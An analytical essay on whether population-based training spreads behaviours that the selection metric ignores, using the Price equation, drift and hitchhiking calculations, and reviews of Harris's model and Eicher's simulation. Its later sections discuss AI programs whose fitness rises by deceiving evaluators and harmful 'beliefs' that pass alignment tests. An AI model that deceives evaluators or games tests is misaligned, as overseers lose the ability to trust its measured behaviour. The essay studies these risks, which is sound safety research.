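# Does selecting on a metric spread unmeasured failures through population-based training?

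## How population-based training works, and what counts as an unmeasured failure

Population-based training (PBT) trains several neural networks in parallel and periodically replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. Researchers at DeepMind introduced it in 2017 to choose hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network learns but that the learning itself does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. DeepMind later used PBT for agents that play Quake III Arena and StarCraft II. Its use on large language models is recent, and *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) presents itself as one of the first systematic studies.

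Each model in the population is a member, and the procedure uses a score, the selection metric, to decide which members to copy and which to overwrite. No score measures everything, but a copy reproduces the whole network, so a bad behaviour that the metric misses could spread if a member that has it scores well for other reasons. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether, or how much, this happens by planting an unmeasured failure in a PBT population and tracking it. The answer has to come from theory, simulations and experiments run for other purposes.

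### The training loop

*Population based training of neural networks* (Jaderberg, 2017), a post for general readers, describes PBT as a hybrid of two older ways of finding hyperparameters, random search and hand tuning. In random search, engineers train many networks independently with different settings and keep the best one, which wastes most of the computation on bad settings. In hand tuning, they run one training after another and adjust the settings as they go, which can take weeks or months. PBT starts like random search, but the runs exchange information before they finish.

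*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm. Each member of the population has weights θ, hyperparameters h and a latest score p. The member first takes a step of gradient descent using its current hyperparameters, which shifts its weights in whatever direction improves the training objective. The program then evaluates the member. For game-playing agents, the score was the average reward over the last ten episodes. For translation models, it was BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, on a fixed set of sentences.

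Usually the member just keeps training. The program compares it with the others only when it counts as ready, which depends mostly on how long it has trained: 2,000 steps for the translation models, 5,000 for a set of image generators, and between one and ten million steps in the environment for the game-playing agents. The interval has to be long enough for gradient descent to have an effect under the current settings.

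A ready member then undergoes selection. Under the standard rule, truncation selection, the program ranks all members by score, and any member in the bottom 20% copies the weights and hyperparameters of a member drawn at random from the top 20%. The other members continue unchanged. The program then perturbs each copied hyperparameter by multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random and independently for each, so a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0008 or 0.0012. Training then resumes, and when it ends, the algorithm returns the member with the highest score.

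In a population of 20, the four lowest members copy from the four highest. If all four copy at once, each of the top four is copied once on average, but because the draw is random, each has about a 32% chance of not being copied at all. In practice, members usually become ready at different times, and the original algorithm does not synchronise them.

The numbers vary between implementations. The documentation for *PopulationBasedTraining*, the Ray software library's version of PBT, gives a default of 25% at each end of the ranking, and a 25% chance of drawing a fresh value for a hyperparameter instead of multiplying the old one. *Fast Population-Based Reinforcement Learning on a Single Machine* (2022) used 30% and redrew the hyperparameters. Some versions don't rank the population. In a binary tournament, a member picks another at random and copies it if its score is better. The t-test variant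 also requires the difference to be statistically significant. Because their language models have noisy scores and they wanted to preserve diversity, Xu and colleagues replace a member only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best by more than a set margin. If it trails by less, it keeps its weights and only gets new hyperparameters.

### What a copy carries

In the standard algorithm, the copy's weights are exactly the source's weights, and the random change falls on the settings alone. Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, a mathematical treatment of PBT, write the copying step as

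θ′ = θ\*,  h′ = h\* + σξ

where the star marks the chosen source, ξ is random noise and σ sets its strength. (They add noise where the 2017 version multiplies, but the division of labour is the same.) Weights therefore change in two ways only: by gradient descent, gradually, and by wholesale replacement.

Versions of the method differ in what else they copy. Each of the 2017 image generators was a pair of networks, one producing images and one judging them, and a copy included both. Xu and colleagues also transfer the optimiser state, the running record of past gradients that shapes the next updates, and mix the two members' hyperparameters, taking each from the source with probability one half. In the Quake experiments of *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), the losing agent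 also copied the better agent's internal reward, the table that converts game events into the reward it learns from. This seems important for failures because an agent can inherit the reward that taught a bad habit as well as the habit itself.

At the moment of copying, the copy computes the same function of its inputs as the source, so a behaviour stored in the weights is copied intact. However, some settings affect behaviour directly and can change after copying. The Quake agents had a slower memory component whose update interval was a hyperparameter redrawn at random after copying, so a copy with identical weights could immediately play somewhat differently. In the language-model version, the temperature (the randomness of the model's word choice) used during evaluation can also mutate.

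A few variants alter the weights too. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) uses a "shrink-perturb" operation, which keeps a fraction of the old weights and blends in fresh random ones. Both exact copying and full reinitialisation did substantially worse in its tests. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) allows hyperparameters that change the network's architecture, in which case the copy receives only the weights that still have a counterpart. For these variants, someone would need to check the assumption that the copy has whatever the source had.

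### The reward, the metric and what neither records

Simulated robots that learn to walk are a common test bed. *Simultaneous Training of First- and Second-Order Optimizers in Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains PBT populations on simulated walkers and similar bodies, with distance as the goal and episodes of at most 1,000 steps. In a hypothetical version, each robot receives a small reward for forward speed at every time step, minus a penalty for motor effort. Gradient descent uses this training reward to change the weights. The program ranks the robots by a selection metric, the average distance they travelled over their last ten episodes. Neither the training reward nor the selection metric measures how hard the feet strike the ground, what the arms are doing, or whether the robot would stay up on gravel.

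The training reward and the selection metric can be nearly the same, as they were for the 2017 game-playing agents, which were ranked by the same episode rewards they trained on. They can also differ by design. The Quake agents learned from their internal rewards but were selected by their estimated probability of winning. Xu and colleagues reward individual answers on training tasks but rank models on a separate validation set. Jaderberg and colleagues describe handling this difference as the main purpose of PBT, since gradient descent often cannot directly use the metric people care about.

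*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* illustrates the method with a two-weight example. The true score is Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which is highest when both weights are zero. Gradient descent has no access to Q, so it optimizes a stand-in, 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), in which the hyperparameters h₀ and h₁ set how much each weight counts. If both weights start at 0.9 and h is (1, 0), training drives θ₀ to zero but leaves θ₁ at 0.9, and the true score stalls at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. A second worker with h at (0, 1) stalls at the same score because it reduces only θ₁. Under PBT, the weaker worker copies the better one every four iterations and slightly perturbs its update direction, and the pair reaches the optimum.

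If we add a third weight, θ₂, that appears in neither formula (the original example has none), its gradient is zero, so training doesn't change it. The first time one worker copies the other, both end up with the source's initial θ₂, and nothing later in the process can change it. In real networks, though, the same weights affect many behaviours, and an update that improves one often disturbs others, so a behaviour outside both formulas may still change.

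From here on, an unmeasured failure means a bad behaviour that the selection metric does not register as bad. Whether a behaviour counts as one therefore depends on the metric. For example, Li and colleagues let the score be a tuple of several measures. If one of them were the force of the robot's footfall, stamping would be an ordinary failure instead of an unmeasured one.

### Three kinds of failure

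Some unmeasured failures raise the score, so selection favours the members that have them. A simulated robot might learn to push its foot into the floor at an angle that makes the physics engine fling it forward. It covers more distance but would not walk at all in the real world. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases of evolved creatures that exploited simulator bugs in this way. Tuning can also push a simulator past its limits without a population. AIhub's *the importance of hyperparameter optimization for model based reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a learning algorithm that, after enough tuning, set off warnings that the simulation had become unstable.

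A score-neutral failure does not change the metric. For example, a robot might swing one arm in a wide arc at head height, which doesn't lower its score on an empty track but would be dangerous next to a person. Failures that the evaluation never triggers are also score-neutral, such as walking off a ledge when the test ground has no ledges. Rare failures are nearly score-neutral in practice. If a robot falls over in one episode out of a hundred, about 90% of its ten-episode averages will contain no falls, and in those rounds it ranks as if the fault did not exist.

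Some unmeasured failures lower the score through a side effect. For example, a robot's gait might slam the knee against its stop at every stride. This would wreck the joint on a real machine, and it also shortens each step by a few centimetres. The metric includes the lost distance but not the damage. Selection therefore works against the gait only to the extent that the lost distance lowers the score, and a robot that is excellent in other respects can slam its knees and still rank in the top fifth.

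A failure can also change from one kind to another during training. For example, lunging forward and collapsing is a good strategy while the rest of the population stands still, but it becomes a poor one once the others can walk.

### Copied, common, lasting

"Does the failure spread?" runs together several questions that need different evidence.

Inheritance concerns whether a copy has the same failure as its source after a single copying event. One would test this by comparing the two right after copying, before further training. Standard PBT almost guarantees inheritance by construction, apart from the exceptions above, so showing inheritance alone is weak evidence of a wider problem.

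Counting the members that have the failure in each round shows whether it is becoming more common in the population. If the arm-swinging robot is one of 20 and ranks in the top four, it leaves one copy on average, making two arm-swingers. Biologists call this hitchhiking, where a trait spreads because the member that has it is copied for a different reason. But a rising count doesn't show that copying was responsible, because all 20 robots face the same training reward, which might teach most of them to swing an arm independently. Separating the two explanations requires either a record of which robots copied which or a control group of the same size that trains without copying. Such control groups are fairly standard. Xu and colleagues, for example, compare eight PBT learners with eight independent ones on equal computing budgets, but they use the comparison to measure task performance,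 not to count side effects.

Persistence is whether the failure survives after it is copied. Gradient descent keeps changing the copy's weights, under new settings, and may weaken the behaviour, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. Some behaviours do disappear. The Quake agents, for example, at one stage followed a teammate who carried the flag, but had stopped doing so by later in training. A failure can also disappear because the program overwrites the members that carry it. It could in principle return even then, because Xu and colleagues let a weak member copy from saved earlier checkpoints as well as from current peers.

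Almost any combination of answers is possible. A copy may inherit a failure but be replaced at the next ranking, so the failure never becomes common. Under truncation selection, a mid-ranked robot is neither copied nor overwritten, so it may keep a failure for a long time without passing it on. For someone using the result, the number of members with the failure may matter less than whether the final member has it, because PBT returns only one.

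### The same loop with prompts

Much of this carries over to prompts, the written instructions that steer a language model. In prompt evolution, the population consists of texts, and the model's weights usually stay fixed. The program scores each text by how well the model does with it, discards weak ones, copies strong ones and rewrites part of each copy. Copies inherit wording, so an unmeasured failure can be as plain as a sentence telling a customer-service assistant to promise refunds, if none of the test questions involve refunds. Unlike in the robot case, no gradient descent acts on the text between rounds, so whether the sentence persists depends on the rewriting and on selection. The rewriting also changes the inherited text itself, whereas standard PBT perturbs only the training settings and not the inherited weights, so a single edit can delete the sentence or carry it over word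 for word. Xu and colleagues point to methods that already combine the two approaches by updating prompts and weights together, and suggest that their own system could mutate an agent's system prompt along with its learning rate.

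## What selection theory predicts for a trait the metric ignores

In the early 1970s, the evolutionary theorist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. The equation doesn't depend on genes. It uses a population at two moments and a record of which later members descend from which earlier ones, and a PBT run with a copying log has both.

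### The Price equation

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it by rearranging the definition of a change in an average. With fitness scaled so that its average is one, it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is any property one can measure in a member, and z̄ is its average over the population. For a failure that a member either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0, and z̄ is the share of members that have it. The relative fitness w is the number of places a member's descendants occupy after the round. A member that only keeps its own place has w = 1, because it counts as its own descendant. A member that also fills one overwritten place has w = 2, and an overwritten member has w = 0. Δz is the difference in z between a member and its descendants.

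The first term is the covariance of the trait with copying success, which is positive when members with the trait fill more places than members without it. The second term is the average change from parent to offspring, weighted by each parent's w.

Suppose four of ten members have a failure, including the two ranked highest but neither of the two ranked lowest. The program then copies the top two over the bottom two.

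| Members | Failure (z) | Places after copying (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 highest-ranked | 1 | 2 |
| 2 in the middle | 1 | 1 |
| 4 in the middle | 0 | 1 |
| 2 lowest-ranked | 0 | 0 |

The average of w × z is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/10 = 0.6. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 1 × 0.4, leaves a covariance of 0.2, so the share of members with the failure goes from 0.4 to 0.6. If the next stretch of training then removes the failure from 10% of its carriers, the second term is −0.1 × 0.6 = −0.06 and the share falls to 0.54. (This is an average over many runs, since no single run can cure six tenths of a robot.)

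The arithmetic is the same whether the failure helped the top two reach their rank or they merely happened to have it, so one round can't distinguish these cases. Many rounds can, because chance alone is as likely to make the failure rarer in the next round as more common.

*The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) rewrites the covariance as a regression coefficient times a variance. For a trait that members either have or lack, the coefficient is the gap in average w between carriers and non-carriers, which is 1.5 − 0.67 = 0.83 in the example. The variance is the carriers' share times the non-carriers' share, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the product is 0.2 again. When a failure is rare, the variance is small, so selection changes the failure's share only slowly at first. The variance is zero when every member has the failure.

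That second situation is probably common. If engineers start a population from one pretrained language model that already has the failure, every member has it, and selection can't change how common it is. Selection can act on the failure only after training has removed it from some members but not others, and there is no particular reason to expect that if the training reward also ignores the failure.

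### What training contributes

Standard PBT copies the weights unchanged, so for a behaviour stored in the weights, Δz is zero at the moment of copying. Almost all of the second term builds up between rankings, mostly through gradient descent. The perturbation mainly acts indirectly, by changing the settings for gradient descent, although changing a setting such as the sampling temperature can alter behaviour immediately. For evolved prompts, the second term includes the effect of rewriting the text.

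The term can be positive or negative. If training had introduced the failure into a tenth of the members without it, instead of removing it from a tenth of the members with it, the share in the example would have ended at 0.64.

The effect of training also depends on whose descendants it changes. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) points out that a parent that reproduces little contributes little to the average change in transmission. In the example, correcting all the descendants of the two top-ranked members would remove the failure from four places, while correcting the two carriers in the middle would remove it from only two.

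In an experiment by Borghi and colleagues, the two terms acted in opposite directions, though on the score itself rather than on an unmeasured trait. They trained 100 members on a simple two-weight problem, with copying every 50 training steps. The median score jumped at each copying event and then fell until the next one. It fell because the training loss was a biased version of the score. Perturbation shifted the bias, and gradient descent then moved the weights towards the wrong target.

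When selection spreads a failure and training removes it, the two can settle into a balance. Suppose carriers fill 50% more places than non-carriers in every round and training cures 10% of carriers per round. A short calculation gives a stable share of 70%. If carriers fill less than about 11% more places, the failure eventually disappears. So training that steadily removes a failure may still leave it in most of the population, if the failure raises the score enough. (The calculation assumes that training never creates the failure anew and that the advantage stays constant, which in a real run it probably wouldn't.)

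### A failure unrelated to the score

Suppose the failure is unrelated to current and future scores, and training neither creates nor removes it. The figures below are original calculations from the copying rule, not measurements from a training run.

Both Price terms have an expected value of zero, so the expected share of members with the failure stays constant, but the actual share changes by chance, which is called drift. If one member in a population of 20 has the failure under the 20% rule, there is a 20% chance that it ranks in the bottom four and the failure disappears in the first round, and about a 14% chance that it is copied at least once. If copying continues for long enough, drift stops only when no member has the failure or all of them do. Because the expected share stays constant, the probability that all members end up with the failure, called fixation, equals its starting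 share. A neutral failure that starts in one member out of 40 therefore has a 2.5% chance of fixation.

The same figure holds when selection is strong and the scores are accurate. All 40 members eventually descend from a single founder, determined by the scores. If the failure is unrelated to the scores, that founder has a one in 40 chance of carrying it. If it does, selection for the score spreads the failure to the whole population, an effect called hitchhiking.

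With 40 independently trained models, an engineer who keeps only the best one also has a 2.5% chance of getting the failure, so PBT does not make the returned model worse on average. But an engineer who discovers the failure in the best model after independent training can switch to one of the 39 others, which don't have it. After PBT has run to fixation, either all 40 models have the failure or none do, so an engineer who finds it in the best model has no replacement in the population.

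When many failures are possible, at least one will usually spread to the whole population. Suppose there are 100 neutral failures, each present in one of 40 founders, independently of the others. The chance that the winning founder has none of them is 0.975 to the power of 100, or about 8%. In the other 92% of runs, at least one failure ends up in every member. The expected number of failures per member stays at 2.5, but all the members now have the same ones.

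The same reasoning applies to new failures that arise during training. If each of N members develops a given kind of neutral failure with a small probability u per round, about Nu new cases appear each round, and each has a 1/N chance of fixation. The population therefore accumulates universal failures at a rate of u per round, the same rate as for one model trained alone. A bigger population produces more failures, but each one is less likely to spread to every member.

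Hitchhiking is more complete in PBT than in most animals because PBT copies the whole network, whereas sexual reproduction reshuffles genes and gradually separates a useful gene from its neighbours. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its estimated effect on the training reward, but copying spreads everything in a successful member equally, including the parts that didn't contribute to its success.

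The most demanding condition of the neutral case is that the failure be unrelated to *future* scores. A robot that relies on a crude shortcut may rank as well as its peers today but learn more slowly from then on. Its shortcut would then have no covariance with copying success this round but a negative covariance ten rounds later. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) accounts for this with the lineage exponent, the long-run average growth rate of a program's whole line of descendants. In that model, a line whose exponent is below the whole population's dies out, however fit its first member was.

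Harris also discusses survival of the flattest, a known result in biology. Organisms on a high but narrow fitness peak can lose to others on a lower, broader one, because mutation pushes offspring off the narrow peak. Similarly, a trait that makes a network tolerant of changed hyperparameters might spread in PBT even if it adds nothing to the score in the round when it first appears, because copies with the trait are harmed less by the perturbation.

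### How soon all members share an ancestor

Fixation takes time, and a training run may end first. A rough upper figure for that time comes from the case where scores carry no lasting information, so the program in effect ranks the 20 members at random each round. These calculations are also original and assume that all members become ready at the same time.

After one round, four of the 190 possible pairs of members consist of a copy and its source. The four copies also form six pairs among themselves. Each copy draws its source at random from the top four, so two copies share a source with probability one quarter, which adds 1.5 pairs on average. An average of 5.5 pairs out of 190, or 2.9%, therefore come from the same member of the previous round. At that rate, two members' most recent common ancestor is on average 190/5.5, or about 35, rounds back.

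For the whole population, the standard approximation in population genetics multiplies the pairwise time by 2(1 − 1/N), which gives about 66 rounds when N = 20. This figure is only a guide, because the approximation assumes that lines merge two at a time, while a PBT round can merge several at once. The translation models in the 2017 experiments became ready every 2,000 steps, so 66 rounds would take 132,000 steps. Doubling the population roughly doubles the number of rounds.

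Real scores carry information, and copies inherit much of what made their source score well. At the other extreme, one founder's descendants would always outrank everyone else. If the random draws come out at their averages, that founder's line holds 2 places after one round, then 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, so it takes over in six rounds. Actual runs with 20 members should mostly fall between six rounds and 66, and recorded family trees can show where each run falls.

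Once all members share an ancestor, they share any of its behaviours that training has not since changed. An audit early in a run can compare members that still differ, but after a few dozen rounds every member may have the same failure.

### A failure correlated with the score

Most failures are probably related to the score in some way. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 20% average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom 20% average 1.4 below it. Replacing the bottom group with copies of the top group therefore raises the population's mean score by 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.56 standard deviations, or about 0.53 in a population of only 20. The mean of a trait whose correlation with the score is r moves by about 0.56r of the trait's own standard deviations. For example, if robots are scored on distance and the force of their footsteps correlates with distance at 0.3, one round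 raises the average force by about 0.17 standard deviations, although nobody selected for it. If the correlation is −0.3, the average force falls by the same amount.

These steps get smaller unless gradient descent under different settings creates new differences between members. One round of 20% truncation cuts the variance of the scores to about 69% of its former value.

Chance also shifts a trait's average. In a population of 20, the average for a trait unrelated to the score typically moves up or down by about 0.17 standard deviations per round. A real correlation with the score therefore has to exceed about 0.3 for its effect in a single round to be larger than the typical random shift. But this effect accumulates in one direction while random shifts partly cancel, so over ten rounds a correlation of 0.1 is enough to match them, provided training keeps renewing the variation. So a rise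 in stamping over two or three rounds is very weak evidence that the score favours it.

Noise in the evaluation weakens the directed part of the trait's change. If half of the variance in measured scores is luck, every correlation with the measured score is multiplied by about 0.71, and the trait moves by 0.40r instead of 0.56r. If the scores are entirely luck, the trait doesn't move in any consistent direction. The program still overwrites a fifth of the population each round, so drift doesn't weaken, and whether an unmeasured failure spreads depends more on chance and less on its relation to the score.

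Averaging each member's score over more episodes has the opposite effect. When Borghi and colleagues trained 500 networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, longer averaging windows gave steadier evaluations and faster convergence. Selection on a steadier score should also be more effective at favoring any failure that raises the score.

Some failures change how much a robot's score varies between evaluations. An erratic robot that travels the same average distance as its peers has more very good and very bad evaluations. Under symmetric truncation, these roughly balance out because the program both copies and overwrites the robot more often. However, PBT ends by returning the single member with the highest score, which favours the erratic robot.

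### When deception adds to fitness

Harris analyses a failure that raises fitness directly. The paper models programs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each lineage receives. A program's fitness is the sum of contributions from capability and from deception, which means manipulating whoever evaluates the program. Harris proves that the average contributions from capability and deception both approach the highest values that programs in the model can reach.

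The reachable contributions to fitness from capability and deception, plotted on separate axes, span a rectangle. Total fitness reaches its maximum only at the corner where both contributions are greatest, so a population whose total fitness approaches the maximum must approach that corner.

The proof needs several assumptions. Programs must pass on the two components independently, so that a deceptive program is no more or less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor. Reachable fitness must have an upper limit. Every program must also have at least a fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which then produces only identical copies of itself. Harris calls this last condition η-locking. Without it, even average fitness may not rise, because changes between parent and offspring can undo the gains from selection.

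PBT matches this model only loosely. Its members keep training after each copying event, so none is locked, although the saved checkpoints that weak members can copy in Xu and colleagues' system come fairly close. Truncation selection works by rank, so a member's copying success depends on the other members and is not a fixed sum of two parts. Independence is probably the most doubtful assumption for neural networks, because the same weights affect many behaviours. If more deception reduced capability, the rectangle would lose its top corner, and the outcome would depend on how much capability was lost for each increase in deception.

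If deception contributes nothing to fitness, the theorem does not limit how common it becomes. Harris therefore suggests that allocating resources by automated, objective tests instead of human judgement could remove the selection for deceiving human evaluators. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

Another theorem in the paper is closer to the general case of an unmeasured trait. Harris treats a program's usefulness to humans as partly random, with odds that depend only on its fitness. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, and if average usefulness changes continuously with fitness, expected usefulness approaches the average for programs of maximum fitness. The theorem can be applied to a failure by counting programs that have it as 0 and programs that lack it as 1. If 5% of mediocre walking robots slam their knees but 30% of the best possible ones do, the expected share approaches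 30%. The result depends on the failure's frequency among top scorers, which engineers can't observe early in a run because no program has reached the top yet.

### Whether training erases ancestry

Hitchhiking requires that descendants inherit their ancestors' traits. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, distinguishes heritable from nonheritable learning. In heritable learning, individuals pass on the parameters they have learned. In nonheritable learning, they pass on only the parameters they started with, as animals pass on their genes but not their experience. PBT looks like a clear case of heritable learning because it copies trained weights, but the analysis by Borghi and colleagues suggests that it might sometimes behave like nonheritable learning.

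Their model treats training as fast and selection as slow, since thousands of gradient steps usually separate two copying events. In the limit of infinitely fast training, the weights settle completely between copying events, and the population takes the form

f(t, θ, h) = ρ(t, h) μ(θ | h)

where ρ is the distribution of hyperparameters at time t and μ is the equilibrium distribution of weights for given hyperparameters. For plain gradient descent with uniform noise, μ is proportional to exp(−βL(θ, h)), so weights with a low training loss L are the most likely, and β controls how strongly. The weights that a member inherited appear nowhere in the formula.

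If this held exactly, no failure could hitchhike in the weights, but a failure could still spread through the settings. Suppose a high learning rate produces arm-swinging in 30% of robots and a low one in 10%, and the high rate wins on distance. As the high rate replaces the low one, the share of arm-swingers triples, even though no robot inherits the habit itself. Training fresh robots under the winning settings could distinguish the two routes. If they swing their arms as often as the PBT population does, the settings explain the habit. If they rarely do, the population probably inherited the habit through copied weights.

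The paper's experiments give some idea of how far the limit applies. On a problem whose loss has a single valley, the distribution of hyperparameters came closer to the limiting model as the number of training steps between copying events rose from 20 to 50 to 100. Another test ran 100,000 members on the Himmelblau function, a standard test surface with four equally good minima. The population gathered around one minimum, whereas at full equilibrium some members would sit near each of the four. This may be largely because all the members started in a small box near the centre, but either way the final weights still depended on the population's history.

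A score can miss which valley a network occupies. Borghi and colleagues also acknowledge that gradient descent may move slowly along connected sets of equally good solutions instead of reaching equilibrium. Changing an unmeasured trait that also has no effect on the training loss moves a network along such a set. In the earlier example of a third weight θ₂ that appears in neither formula, gradient descent without noise preserves the inherited value forever. With noise, the value wanders without limit, and there is no equilibrium distribution because nothing confines θ₂. (Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, would confine it and slowly erase the inherited value.) Fast training therefore seems likely to erase the influence of ancestry on behaviours that strongly affect the training loss, and least likely to erase it for behaviours that affect neither the loss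 nor the score.

The model also assumes an infinitely large population, which removes drift. Borghi and colleagues leave finite populations to future work, so their equations cannot represent a neutral failure that spreads by chance to every member of a population of 20 or 40.

### The objection to selection arguments

Some researchers in AI alignment distrust arguments from selection in general. In their view, "the process selects for X, so the result will have X" skips the important step of explaining how gradient descent forms behaviour. Gradient descent learns only from episodes that happen. If a robot could cover more distance by curling up and rolling, but no robot ever tries it, neither training nor copying can spread the trick, however much it would raise the score. Many dispositions also fit the same history of scores. A robot that runs to cover ground and one that runs towards the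 light at the end of the track can rank equally, so selection alone gives no reason to expect one over the other.

This objection is strongest when "selection" is a metaphor for gradient descent on a single network. In PBT the selection is literal, since a program ranks whole networks and copies some of them. The first Price term also doesn't require a theory of how a trait arose. If members differ measurably in how hard they stamp, and that difference correlates with rank, copying will change the average. The objection still applies to where the differences come from.

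The second Price term, E(wΔz), includes whatever gradient descent does to a behaviour between two rankings, so the equation accounts for training but doesn't predict what training will do. Critics of the equation in biology have emphasised this limitation. Frank reports that Nowak and Highfield called it a tautology, and that van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is an identity but defends it as a useful way to separate causes. He concedes that in its general form it lacks the information to follow a population over several rounds. The share of 0.54 in the ten-member example is therefore not a forecast for the next round. Forecasting that round would require a new covariance and a new estimate of what training does.

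Frank's 2025 paper extends the same notation to gradient descent on a single network by letting the spread of the population shrink to zero. The shared notation does not prove that gradient descent and copying have the same side effects, since Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure and "not an empirical hypothesis".

In simulated populations, a researcher can set both terms in advance. In a real PBT run, someone would have to measure them by testing every member for the failure just before each copying event and again just before the next. The first test and the copying log together give the covariance, and the change between the two tests gives the effect of perturbation and training.

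## Simulated populations and digital evolution

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gives every member of a population known failures and tracks them under selection. The simulation contains no neural networks. Each member is a set of 50 "beliefs" drawn from a pool of 3,000, and each belief has a signal and a true value. The signal is how much the belief raises or lowers the member's score on an alignment test, and the true value is the good or harm the belief would do in the world. The selection metric is the test score, which depends only on the signals. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its true value is negative but its signal is positive, so that it is harmful but raises the test score, although the model does not represent any intention to deceive.

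The test has 75 or 100 questions, and each one touches a random tenth of the pool. A member's score on a question is the average signal of those of its beliefs that the question touches, and its test score is the average over questions. After each round, the program replaces the whole population of 300. It draws each new member's parent at random, with probability proportional to exp(βF), where F is the parent's test score and β sets how strict selection is. This rule is called a softmax. With β at 5, a member that scores 0.4 leaves about 1.65 times as many copies as one that scores 0.3, and with β at 15 it leaves about 4.5 times as many. (These sizes come from Eicher's earlier online write-up, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, so the final runs may differ slightly.)

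Eicher adds complications in five levels, with 50 runs per setting. At Level 0, copies are exact, and Eicher varies either β or ρ, the correlation between signal and value across the pool. Level 1 varies both together. Level 2 groups the beliefs into three clusters. Level 3 adds mutation, which replaces some of a copy's beliefs with random ones from the pool. It also adds questions that involve related beliefs together. At Level 4, the test and the evaluators can change during the run.

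### When the test ignores harm

If ρ is zero, the test contains no information about harm. Half of all beliefs are harmful and half of those pass the test, so these deceptive beliefs start at 25% of the total. After selection, their share averages 34.7%. Yet the average true value per belief hardly changes, ending at −0.028 with a standard deviation of 0.120 between runs, on a scale where individual beliefs have a standard deviation of 1.

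Both results can hold because selection removes any belief that fails the test, harmful or beneficial. Eicher reports the final figure of 0.347. The other final figures below follow if selection treats both kinds of belief alike.

| Kind of belief | Share before selection | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, passes | 0.25 | 0.347 |
| Beneficial, passes | 0.25 | about 0.35 |
| Harmful, fails | 0.25 | about 0.15 |
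| Beneficial, fails | 0.25 | about 0.15 |

Harmful beliefs make up half of the total before and after selection, as expected of a score-neutral failure. But the test marks down half of the harmful beliefs at the start and only about 30% of them by the end. Selection on this test therefore doesn't spread harm, but it makes the remaining harm harder to find with the same test.

At perfect correlation (ρ = 1), the deceptive share is 0 both before and after selection, because signal and value are the same number and no belief can be deceptive. Eicher gives the expected share before selection as 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, which is 0.25 at ρ = 0 and 0 at ρ = 1. At ρ = 1, selection does improve the average true value, from zero to 0.398.

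At an intermediate correlation of ρ = 0.5, the write-up's default, the formula gives a starting deceptive share of 0.167. In the runs that varied β, the deceptive share ended between 0.190 and 0.214, while the average true value rose to between 0.174 and 0.227. If those runs used the default ρ, the population became more beneficial on average and also more deceptive by Eicher's measure. A rising deceptive share is therefore weak evidence that a population is getting worse.

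Much of Level 0 probably amounts to picking one founder. With exact copying, every later member has the same combination of beliefs as some founder. The average of 50 signals has a standard deviation of about 0.14 between founders, so the highest of 300 such averages should be about 0.41. Eicher's final test scores were between 0.39 and 0.43 at every value of ρ, which is consistent with descendants of the best founder, or one close to it, taking over. The spread of 0.120 in true value also fits, since the average value of one founder's beliefs varies by about 0.14 too. So at ρ = 0, hitchhiking leaves the average over many runs unchanged but makes some populations noticeably more harmful than they were at the start, and others less harmful.

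This would also explain why β had little effect on the final figures and mainly changed how quickly the population settled. Eicher varied β and ρ together at Level 1. When ρ was below 0.6, stricter selection was associated with slightly lower true value, but the effect was too weak to appear in the deceptive share.

### The three-cluster result

At Level 2, benign beliefs average 0.7 on both signal and value. Neutral beliefs average 0.2 on signal and 0.1 on value. Deceptive beliefs average 0.7 on signal but −0.7 on value, so they score as highly on the test as benign ones. When the deceptive cluster's proportion is 0.1, the final deceptive share is 0.318. Eicher calls this "a troubling result", since the share appears to have tripled.

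However, the two figures measure different things. The 0.1 is the weight of one cluster, while the 0.318 counts every belief with a negative value and a positive signal, whichever cluster it came from. The clusters overlap, so with the spreads given in the write-up, about 31% of neutral beliefs and 8% of benign ones are harmful and pass, along with 91% of those in the deceptive cluster. The weights also don't add up to one. The other two clusters have weights of 0.3 each, which makes a cluster with weight 0.1 one seventh of the pool. (Eicher notes that a weight of 0.3 gives three equal clusters, which confirms this reading.)

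Combining these figures, deceptive beliefs make up about 0.30 of the pool before selection, compared with 0.318 at the end. For a cluster weight of 0.5, the same calculation gives a starting share of about 0.52, compared with 0.553 at the end. These increases of about 0.02 and 0.03 are less than half the standard deviation between runs, but they may still be real because they are averaged over 50 runs. Because the test can't distinguish benign beliefs from deceptive ones, selection can only reduce the neutral cluster, and the other two grow in proportion to their starting sizes.

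### Adding mutation

Mutation lets members acquire combinations that no founder had. At β = 15, the final test score was 0.962 with mutation and 0.698 without it, a gain of 38%. The average true value did not improve. With mutation, it was −0.058 at β = 1 and −0.083 at β = 15, compared with a starting average of about −0.04 implied by the write-up's cluster weights.

This happens mostly because the test cannot distinguish benign beliefs from deceptive ones. If selection removed every neutral belief and kept the other two clusters in their original proportions, the population's average value would be −0.10. Stricter selection with mutation moves its average towards that figure. Mutation thus lets the program raise the test score further, but this brings no benefit because the test measures the wrong thing.

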